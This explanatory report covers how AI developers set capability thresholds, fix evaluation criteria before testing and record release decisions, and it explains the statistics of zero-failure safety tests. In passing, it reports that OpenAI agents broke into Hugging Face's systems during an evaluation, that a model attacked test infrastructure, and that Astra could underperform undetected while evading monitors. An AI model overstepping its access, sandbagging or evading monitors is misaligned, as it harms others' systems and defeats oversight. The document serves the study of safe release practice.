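# Fixing AI safety criteria before testing and recording why a model was released

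## From test results to a release decision

Companies that build large AI models test them before releasing them to the public. Many of the tests measure how useful a model is. Others measure whether it could cause deaths or damage on a large scale, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer systems without human direction. Someone at the company then has to decide from those results whether to release the model, in what form and to whom.

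Two practices have developed around the release decision. Pre-specification means stating the test, the pass mark and the resulting action before any results are in. A justification record is a written account of who decided to release or hold back a model, on what evidence and why. Both build on the policies that developers began publishing in 2023 and on the tests and reviews a model goes through before release.

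### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous abilities to safeguards and release decisions. Its core is a conditional promise: if a test shows ability X, safeguard Y must be in place before release. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes two parts to this promise. First, the company states the level of ability, usually called a capability threshold, at which it could be too dangerous to continue without further protection. Second, it commits to adding that protection once a model reaches the threshold, or to stalling further scaling and release if the protection looks insufficient. Ability is used as a proxy for risk because nobody can observe the harm a model will do before it is released, but a tester can check whether it writes working attack code.

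OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or below for risk with their safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or below, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). The later version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two thresholds. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

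The idea came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the proposal to 2023 and the first company policy, from Claude developer Anthropic, to September of that year. The same month, Britain's Technology Secretary asked the leading developers for their safety policies ahead of a summit at Bletchley Park. The companies published them on 27 October, as the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records. The government published its own list of good practices alongside them. One was that firms would set out in advance which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify if they found one, and at what level of dangerous ability they would slow down or pause.

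The conditional form caught on because it let companies keep building while nobody knew when, or whether, a dangerous ability would appear, and it gave governments a stated point at which the building would stop. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, which differ a good deal. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve have passages on accountability, though METR uses that heading for statements that a company intends to set up oversight.

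### One model's path to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI published notices at several stages, so outsiders can follow much of what happened.

Testing starts well before training ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 says that the company generally evaluates several snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in training, and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Training also produces a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers need this version because a model that refuses to answer a question about nerve agents gets the same low score as one that doesn't know the answer. Elicitation is the effort to draw out what a model can do, through prompts, tools or further training.

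Testers base their questions on threat models, which are detailed accounts of how someone might use the model to cause a disaster. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes three common ways of testing against them. The least demanding is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks, further testing may be unnecessary. The second is to test for a bottleneck. If experts think that a lack of laboratory skill keeps novices from making a weapon, testers check whether the model can get a novice through laboratory protocols. The most demanding is to simulate a long stretch of the attack, with some novices using the model and others working without it, and compare how often each group succeeds.

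*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar series of increasingly difficult tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to write attacks on known software flaws. That score may overstate Astra's ability, because its training data may have included those flaws. OpenAI therefore also tested it on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, one of which ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file.

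On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had it. The first finding was enough to make the company pause some of its work, The Free Press Journal reported. A developer that waited for proof of danger would have continued that work through August. To proceed without the stronger safeguards, a developer needs a rule-out, meaning a finding that the model is sufficiently unlikely to have reached the threshold.

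Once a model has crossed a threshold, attention moves to the safeguards. OpenAI had to guard against both malicious users and a model that takes unauthorised actions. To test the model against malicious users, it ran a set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company relies on automated classifiers and later detection to deal with the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

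OpenAI designed the test for unauthorised action after an accident in an earlier evaluation, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and planted tempting targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. The tests took place in a simulated environment, and OpenAI warns against reading the results as rates of misbehaviour in normal use.

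The results then go to reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to separate the people who assess a model from the people who build it. At OpenAI, the reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders. The group can recommend release or ask for more evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

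Safety checks can also apply before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model respects the limits its developer sets) that can block even internal use.

The final decision can also set different levels of access for different functions. OpenAI released Astra broadly but limited its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with a wider programme for defenders to follow.

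### What outsiders can see

The main public record of this process is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. The card for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. About 23 pages cover the catastrophic-risk thresholds in Anthropic's framework, and over 40 cover the model's performance at tasks such as coding, mathematics and office work. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, on a separate schedule, that covers all of its models together.

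The passages that matter most for release are judgements that the test scores only partly support. On automated tests of chemical and biological ability, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, and slightly better on some. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that Opus 5 stayed below its threshold for novel weapons, partly because it had other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in the field. That conclusion may well be right, but a reader with only the automated scores could not have predicted it.

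Developers do report bad news in these documents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, discloses that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". But the public learns such things when the model comes out, after the company has decided to release it. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* says what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended or who made the decision.

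Few outsiders can test a model before release. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Opus 5 itself, and outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did some. The institute's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements and is not guaranteed. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026 that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The minister's announcement followed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete.

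### Two practices, before and after

Both practices appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to show how it meets its obligations under Californian and European law. OpenAI tests models before release and decides in advance what level of performance would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If it then accepts the remaining risk, it documents its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI has a good deal of discretion between these two steps, because its finding on whether a model has crossed the threshold also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

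Pre-specification constrains the decision before the evidence arrives. By the time the results are in, a developer has an expensive model, a launch date and competitors, and so has every reason to read an unclear result kindly. A criterion, meaning the stated result on a stated test that decides whether a model passes, leaves less room for that if it is older than the result. The justification record explains the decision afterwards. It comes too late to narrow the choice, but it allows someone who was not in the room to retrace the reasoning and object to it. (The safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, is a more formal relative.)

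Fixing criteria before testing and recording the reasons for release are each weak without the other. Suppose a developer, Alder, announces in March that it will hold back any model that solves more than 20 of 100 hacking tasks. In June its new model solves 31. No rule requires Alder to report the result, and it puts the model on sale. A competitor, Birch, sets no limit. Its model also solves 31, and Birch chooses a launch date before its safety staff write a careful six-page explanation of why 31 is acceptable.

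Alder had a good criterion but could ignore it, because nobody would ever see the result that violated it. Birch's six pages may be honest and accurate, but readers can't tell whether Birch would have written much the same thing if the model had solved 41. If Birch had committed itself to Alder's criterion, its staff would have had to write a much harder document explaining why they were overriding it.

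Astra's release falls in between. OpenAI published the wording of its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in April 2025, almost sixteen months before it announced that it could not rule that level out, and the finding changed what the company did next. The safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI reports their refusal rate of 91.5% without saying what rate would have been too low.

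The value of such arrangements depends on three questions. The first is what the practices require of a developer, in enough detail that an outsider could tell whether it had complied. The second is whether they make the developer accountable, meaning that it must explain its conduct to a body that can question it and impose consequences. The third is how they decay into ceremonial compliance, where the developer formally completes every step but makes the decision it would have made anyway.

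## What it takes to fix a criterion before testing

Alder, the imaginary developer, promised to hold back any model that solved more than 20 of 100 hacking tasks, but it didn't specify how many attempts or which tools the model would get. Two honest evaluators could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it exceeded the limit. One might allow a single attempt at each task and count 14 solved, while the other might allow ten attempts, supply some hacking tools and count 31. Both would have followed the rule, so Alder could pick whichever count it preferred.

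Pre-specification means settling the test, the pass mark and the resulting action in advance. It is easy to confuse with a forecast, which doesn't commit anyone to an action. Alder's engineers might write in March that the new model will probably solve about 15 tasks, but nobody would have to do anything if they were wrong. A capability threshold, such as "able to break into well-defended systems without human direction", describes a level of ability but not the test that would detect it. A public promise never to release a dangerous model commits the company to an action, but the company can still decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the results.

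A pre-specified plan can stay private, but a company that keeps it on its own server can change it without anyone noticing. Pre-registration solves this by storing a dated copy where the company cannot alter it unnoticed. The date has to be earlier than the results, since a date that is only earlier than publication proves much less. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI models, reports that its plan was time-stamped before the manuscript went online. That guarantee would be too weak for a release test, because a team could finish its analysis, register a plan to match and publish the week after.

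### Rewriting a vague threshold

The threshold "the model significantly helps a novice build a biological weapon" is ambiguous, because "significantly" can mean either "a lot" or "to a statistically significant degree". A result is statistically significant if it would be unlikely had the model made no difference, and whether a trial produces such a result depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. In a trial with thirty people, the result could easily fall short of statistical significance even if the model doubled the novices' success rate.

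*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory tasks that stand in for making a dangerous virus. The criterion below fills in several of the missing parts with the trial's definition of a novice, training period, eight-week limit and blind scoring. The other figures are illustrative.

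| Part of the criterion | Rewritten wording |
|---|---|
| Property measured | The success rate of novices who have the model and the internet, divided by the success rate of novices who have only the internet. A novice has at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the laboratory methods involved. |
| Test set | Three named laboratory tasks, to be finished within eight weeks. A written measurement defines success at each, and a participant succeeds by completing all three. |
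| Elicitation | The release candidate, with its safeguards off and no updates during the trial. Participants get four hours of training in using such models. |
| Scoring method | Staff who don't know which group a sample came from measure it. People who drop out count as failures. |
| Sample size | 1,000 novices, half of them assigned at random to each group. |
| Pass mark | The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is below 2. |
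| Decision rule | Pass: release may go ahead with existing safeguards. Whole interval above 2: stronger safeguards first. Interval that includes 2: stronger safeguards first, unless one larger trial, specified in advance, gives a pass. |
| Dated deposit | An outside body receives the full text before the first participant starts. |
| Deviations | A log gives the date, author and reason for each change, and who had seen which results by then. No change made after anyone has compared the groups can produce a pass. |

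A confidence interval is, roughly, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the criterion requires its upper end to be below 2, the developer must produce evidence against a doubling of success. Failing to find an effect isn't enough, and a small, careless trial usually won't meet the criterion because its interval will be wide.

Setting the limit at 2 is a judgement that no experiment can settle. Someone has to decide how much extra help is tolerable, considering how many novices might try and how much damage one success would do. The original sentence relied on the same judgement but left it implicit in the word "significantly". Stating the limit as a number lets critics argue for a different one, such as 1.5.

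Elicitation is hard to specify. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants who had AI models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. A criterion has to settle beforehand whether it concerns people like these or novices who have become skilled at using a model. Otherwise the developer can choose the less skilled group and call the result realistic.

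A decision rule needs to cover unclear results as well as passes and failures, because people will argue about the unclear ones. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. A developer whose rule omits unclear results will have to decide what they mean as a launch date approaches.

Two evaluators who received the same data would now reach the same verdict. If each ran a separate trial, they could still reach different verdicts by chance. Both could also be wrong if the three tasks are a poor substitute for making a weapon, since precise wording doesn't make a test relevant.

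### How a free choice produces a pass

Suppose an evaluator can choose among three scoring methods, four ways of wording the prompts and three rules for discarding faulty runs, which makes 36 possible analyses of the same model. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of looking safe in any one of them. If the evaluator tries ten independent analyses, the chance that at least one gives a false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which lowers this chance, but trying the other 26 would raise it.

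This can happen without dishonesty. An evaluator who sees an alarming score looks for a bug, finds one and fixes it, but doesn't check a reassuring score in the same way. Each correction may be justified, yet together they bias the results toward reassuring scores.

Developers also have an easier way to pass tests of dangerous abilities, which is to put less effort into eliciting them. In most research, too little effort gives the experimenter a disappointing result. In these tests, a confusing prompt or a short time limit lowers the model's score, which is what the developer hopes for. Fixing the statistics in advance without fixing the elicitation method would therefore leave open the easiest way to pass.

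### A protocol for the whole evaluation

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to make pre-registration routine in AI testing. They object that developers choose what to report after seeing how the model did. They find that recent system cards from some of the largest developers give very little information about why the company chose the reported benchmarks, whether it ran others that it left out, why it tested some behaviours and not others, or whether the test questions overlap with the training data. When a card does justify a benchmark, the main reason is the benchmark's popularity. Readers therefore can't tell whether the published scores are typical or the best of a larger set.

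PREP-Eval divides an evaluation into six phases. In the first, the team writes down what uncertainty it wants to resolve and, separately, what it will measure and how precise the answer must be. It also lists its staff, computing power and access to the model, along with what could go wrong, including an inconclusive result. In the second phase, it surveys the available tests, justifies its choice and specifies the analysis. In the third, it writes a project plan, circulates it for comment, and then deposits the plan and everything decided so far in a time-stamped repository.

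Testing starts only then, in the fourth phase, which covers pilot runs, full data collection and cleaning. In the fifth, the team explores the data, runs the planned analysis and checks whether its statistical assumptions held. The sixth covers conclusions, lessons and next steps, and ends with a second deposit, a final report that explains every departure from the first. The original deposit may be private, but Carro and colleagues prefer a public one that invites comments. A team that has secretly finished its study will struggle to act on a reviewer's request to change the design.

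To illustrate the protocol, they apply it retrospectively to an older exercise in which researchers trained software to find prompts that made GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, state falsehoods. In their reconstruction, the goal was to raise the share of false statements from about 30% to above 70%, using a diverse set of prompts. The share reached 74%, but the prompts were mostly about a handful of political subjects. Because the team had no measure of diversity, nobody could say whether the prompts were diverse enough to meet the goal.

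Under PREP-Eval, deviations from the plan are "completely acceptable" if the team can explain them clearly, and the fifth phase provides for changing the analysis plan after a first look at the data. That is reasonable in research, where readers can discount a result that depends on a late change, but it is too lenient for a release, because the developer who makes the change also acts on the result. A well-explained deviation could turn a failure into a pass the same day. The criterion in the table therefore treats changes differently once someone has compared the groups.

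The protocol also places the deployment decision in the sixth phase, after the analysis, and Carro and colleagues say they do not cover in detail how results should determine that decision. The protocol therefore supplies most of a criterion, but a developer would still have to write the decision rule, and do so in the third phase. Carro and colleagues add that PREP-Eval is less suited to trials of how much a model helps people, and may be counterproductive on very short timelines.

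### A registered study and its departures

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a safety study with a registered plan and a public list of departures from that plan. It tested whether a model's safety scores hold when a developer wraps the model in a scaffold, which is software that organises its work into several steps. Gringras gave six models four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. One let the model reason in a loop with simple tools, one had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer, and one, called map-reduce, split the question into parts for separate copies to work on. After exclusions, 60,112 answers remained.

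The plan specified in advance that a scaffold would count as equivalent to direct use if the plausible range of its effect (a 90% interval) lay entirely within 2 percentage points either way. The reasoning loop and the critic each lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, with ranges inside that margin. Both effects were also statistically significant, because there were enough answers to distinguish even a tiny drop from chance. Without the margin, an author could have reported the same 0.8-point drop as "scaffolds reduce safety" or as "scaffolds make no practical difference". Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, well outside the margin.

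Gringras then checked how far the results depended on choices in the analysis. For the main check, he ran 18 versions of the analysis, varying which benchmarks and models to include and how to count unreadable answers. Map-reduce reduced safety significantly in all 18. The critic had a significant effect in 15 and the reasoning loop in 12, so an analyst who preferred either conclusion about them could have chosen a version that supported it. A wider, exploratory check covered 384 versions, of which 256 included map-reduce. Map-reduce was worse than direct use in 249 of those, and significantly worse in 233. The registered plan was to run between 1,000 and 2,000 versions, and the paper lists the shortfall among its deviations.

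The choice of scoring method mattered far more for some of the secondary findings. An evaluator can decide whether a model refused a request by searching its answer for typical refusal phrases or by asking another AI model to judge it. On the refusal benchmark, the two methods agreed only modestly more than chance would predict. Gringras compared them on five exploratory findings, and in four the keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated the result. One measure for DeepSeek V3.2 fell by 14.2 points under the keyword search but rose by 3.6 under the AI judge. The measured leak of information between a scaffold's steps was 39.3% under the keyword search and 4.4% under the AI judge.

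The registered plan called for the AI judge, but an earlier version of the paper used the keyword search. Registration did not prevent this departure, but it allowed anyone who compared the two documents to identify it. The version of 1 October 2026 returns to the registered method and discloses the change.

The plan also contained a mistake. The 500 questions that Gringras registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to test factual knowledge about AI models. He replaced them in an addendum and kept the originals as a control. A rule against all deviations would have forced him to keep using the original questions to measure sycophancy. A deviation procedure has to stop people from making corrections because of the results those corrections give.

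His results also show why a developer needs to fix the question format along with the pass mark. In a smaller experiment on 60 matched questions about social bias, GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% when it chose from a list of answers and 99.2% when it answered in its own words. The two formats used different scoring methods, so the gap may come from the measurement rather than the model's behaviour. But if a developer had set the pass mark at 95% and left the format open, GPT-5.2 would have failed when choosing from a list and passed when answering in its own words.

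Averages are also risky because they can hide large changes in individual models. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on the sycophancy benchmark and Meta's Llama 4 gained 18.8, but the average across five models moved by less than half a point. A criterion for releasing Opus therefore has to use results from Opus itself, tested in the form customers will use.

### Which number should govern a release?

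The laboratory trial is a harder case because its result is ambiguous even though its researchers were careful. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The participants worked alone on five tasks for eight weeks, without instructions. The primary endpoint, the one result the researchers had named in advance as decisive, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

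Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not significant. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI models and 19% without. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that pooled evidence from all five tasks. Their estimate was that AI assistance multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI models also did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of that group reached the step.

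The registration covers only part of this. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants began work. They registered the detailed statistical plan after the start but before unblinding, when analysts learn who was in which group. They also changed some of the pass marks. After the laboratory work had ended, but still before unblinding, they cut the virus yield that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, citing experimental constraints. That change affects the primary endpoint, but they could not know which group it would help. They added the pooled estimate after the results were in and labelled it post-hoc.

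The choice of whom to exclude also affected the result. In the cell-growing task, the group with AI models did better, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance when all participants were included. It became significant when the 25 people who had dropped out or missed too many sessions were left out. Both analyses are defensible, so someone free to choose between them could report either.

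A finding of "no significant difference" would be a poor basis for releasing a model when the trial was likely to miss a doubling, even though the comparison was registered before anyone saw the data. A limit on the upper end of the interval would be a better criterion. The trial had no such limit, so the verdicts below are based on three possible limits, applied to its published figures.

| Result | Ratio (95% interval) | Limit of 2 | Limit of 2.5 | Limit of 3 |
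|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered endpoint, three core tasks | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Unclear | Unclear | Pass |
| Post-hoc model, same three tasks | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | Unclear | Pass | Pass |
| Post-hoc model, a typical task | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Unclear | Unclear | Pass |

The registered and post-hoc estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, but the choice between them affects the verdict only when the limit is 2.5, not when it is 2 or 3. With a limit of 2.5, a developer who could choose the analysis after testing would use the middle row and release the model. If the rule were fixed in advance, the developer would have to use the registered endpoint, and the verdict would be unclear.

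Even a clear result from this trial could not have decided whether any particular model was released. Participants could switch among models from three companies, and they got access to new ones as the companies released them, including GPT-5 on day 28. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

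### Dangers that nobody planned to test for

A confirmatory analysis follows a plan written before the results are known, while an exploratory one looks for whatever is there. The usual objection to fixing criteria in advance is that the worst dangers may be ones nobody thought to test for. OpenAI, for instance, added its test for attacks on surrounding infrastructure only after the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that looked only for what was in its plan would have missed the problem.

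Carro and colleagues call this objection unfounded, because teams that register their plans can still explore, and registration only shows which findings they had planned. That answers the objection for research, but for a release, somebody still has to decide how to use unplanned findings. A natural rule is to let them block a release but never clear one. A developer then gains nothing by trying ten analyses in search of a pass. Searching just as hard for danger produces false alarms, which waste time and money but don't put a dangerous model on sale.

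The rule works best when the finding is a demonstration. Astra found and exploited two unreported flaws in Chrome, which proved that it had this ability, whether or not anyone had registered the attempt in advance. A hundred failed attempts would have been much weaker evidence that it lacked the ability.

It works less well for statistical hints. Ten independent searches, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would block a harmless model about 40% of the time, and a hundred would block nearly every model. Staff would soon learn to override the alarms, including the real ones. A hint should therefore stop the release only until the developer has run a new test, specified in advance, on fresh data. The pooled estimate from the laboratory trial is such a hint. It would justify a larger trial with progress through the steps specified as an outcome from the start, and the result of that trial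 would then settle the question.

The developer also needs to test any explanation for an alarming result before accepting it, since otherwise the model passes on the basis of an exploratory analysis. When map-reduce lowered the safety scores, Gringras suspected that the scaffold was dropping the list of possible answers before the copies of the model saw it. He put the list back and tested five models on 200 questions. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama 4, so a developer that had accepted the explanation without testing it would have been wrong about Llama 4.

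A developer will still be inclined to explore less if exploration can only delay a launch. To counter this, the developer can commit in advance to an amount of exploration without specifying what it should find. Besides its limit of 20 hacking tasks, Alder could commit to giving three outside testers two weeks each with the unrestricted model to look for abilities that the 100 tasks miss, and to publishing whatever they report.

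## How much a passed test can prove

Suppose Alder deposits a criterion that names 520 harmful requests, a scoring method and a pass mark of zero harmful answers. It then runs the test once, and its model passes. Nobody can accuse Alder of moving the pass mark, but a model that answers one in every thousand harmful requests would also pass this test more often than not.

Fixing the criteria before testing stops a developer from choosing the result it prefers, but it can't make the test more sensitive. How much a pass proves depends on which failures the test can detect, and its ability to detect rare failures depends heavily on the number of trials.

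### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the chance that a model gives a harmful answer in a single trial. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a rate of p with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials that a model with that rate would produce a clean result at most 5% of the time:

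(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The tester therefore needs about 3/p trials. Equally, n clean trials put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. A review of drug-safety methods, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, traces its first discussion in medicine to 1975. In one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples, an old contrast agent (a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan) caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in 167. The rule puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known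 risk of the old one. An agent exactly as risky as the old one would cause no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time. Doctors kept reading too much into such records. In 1995, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for surgeons who were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their endoscopic operations.

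The same formula gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate will pass a test that allows no failures:

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Clean trials needed to exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |

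Alder's 520 prompts are plenty to detect a 1% rate of harmful answers but almost useless for detecting a 0.01% rate. Each tenfold drop in the rate requires ten times as many trials. Low rates still matter because models have so many users. At a rate of 0.01%, a million harmful requests would get a hundred harmful answers.

A bound on single trials also doesn't show what an AI agent could achieve over many attempts at a long task. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues estimated the chance that an agent would complete such a task in a single run. They split each task into milestones and started the agent from a prepared position at each one. On one task with four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues asked how many attempts in real use these results could cover if the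 chance of completing the whole task had to stay below 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the record covers up to 185 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed, the record covers only 10. Ten failures at each milestone don't rule out a success rate of nearly 9% at all four. An agent with that rate will rarely succeed four times in a row, but it will get through fairly soon if it can save its progress. A criterion for such a task therefore has to state how many attempts it covers and whether the agent can resume after a failure. It also assumes that the agent does no better from the positions it reaches in real use than from the prepared ones, which can't be checked from the record.

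### Testing until the model passes

A model that gives a harmful answer 0.5% of the time has about a 7% chance of passing Alder's test. If Alder gives it five attempts, each with 520 fresh prompts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − 0.074)⁵, or about 32%. If Alder then reports only a passing attempt, readers won't know that the model usually fails the test.

An honest team can end up here too. It finds a few harmful answers, adjusts the training, and tests the new version on new prompts. If the adjustments do nothing, each new test is another attempt by the same model.

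Reporting every run exposes the problem. Five runs total 2,600 prompts, on which this model would give about 13 harmful answers. Its chance of giving none is roughly two in a million. Pooling the runs is unfair, though, if the team improved the model between them, because the early failures then belong to a different model. In that case, the criterion can allow a fixed number of attempts and make each one harder to pass. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5% across five attempts, Alder would need 915 prompts without a harmful answer in the passing run, compared with 598 for a single attempt. Each attempt needs new prompts, because a model trained on its past failures may have learned only to handle those prompts.

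### Kaur's evidential ceiling

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses this arithmetic to work out, before anyone runs a test, which safety claims it can support. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security firm that could benefit from the paper's conclusion that skilled attacks can be worth far more than standard benchmarks. But the algebra is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone can check it.

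The main tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A result with a ratio of 1 doesn't help tell the two apart. Suppose a dangerous model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. A test of 520 prompts with no failures then has a ratio of about 0.07, and someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of danger at about 7%. If the failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the chance of danger falls only from 50% to 44%.

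The evidential ceiling is the most that any single result can shift the odds that a model is dangerous, given a fixed testing budget. With the 100,000 independent trials Kaur assumes, even a perfect score can't halve those odds if the dangerous rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Rescoring or reformatting the same results doesn't raise this ceiling. Kaur argues that for harms that rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

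Kaur doesn't claim that help with biological weapons, or any other particular harm, falls below that rate, because nobody has good measurements. The failure rate also depends on what the scorer counts. A stricter scorer that counts borderline answers as failures will find more of them, which may make them common enough for a test to detect.

Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. At the 1% rate, with 520 prompts, it is 1.4 times as strong. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with half that rate two or three times. A single failure is fewer than either model would usually produce, so it also makes the lower rate more likely, which makes the comparison less striking.

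In red teaming, people or software deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers often report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Kaur shows that this number alone isn't enough to determine how strongly a failed attack suggests that a model is acceptable. Suppose a red team's campaigns break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence if dangerous models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. If a second team also breaks 90% of dangerous models but breaks 85% of acceptable ones, five of its failed campaigns provide less evidence than one of the first team's.

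These percentages are illustrations, and real ones would be hard to get. To estimate the success rate against dangerous models, a developer has to run the same campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating the rate for acceptable models is harder still, because someone has to decide which models are acceptable. The tester also has to count campaigns rather than prompts, so an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has completed one trial.

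Kaur also audited eight widely used evaluation suites. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate, and none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. Comparing two models takes more prompts than putting a limit on one model's failure rate. If an update halves a 1% failure rate, the chance of detecting the improvement ranges from 15% with XSTest (250 prompts) to 59% with SafetyBench (2,100 questions). With AdvBench (520 prompts), it is 23%. A tester would need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance.

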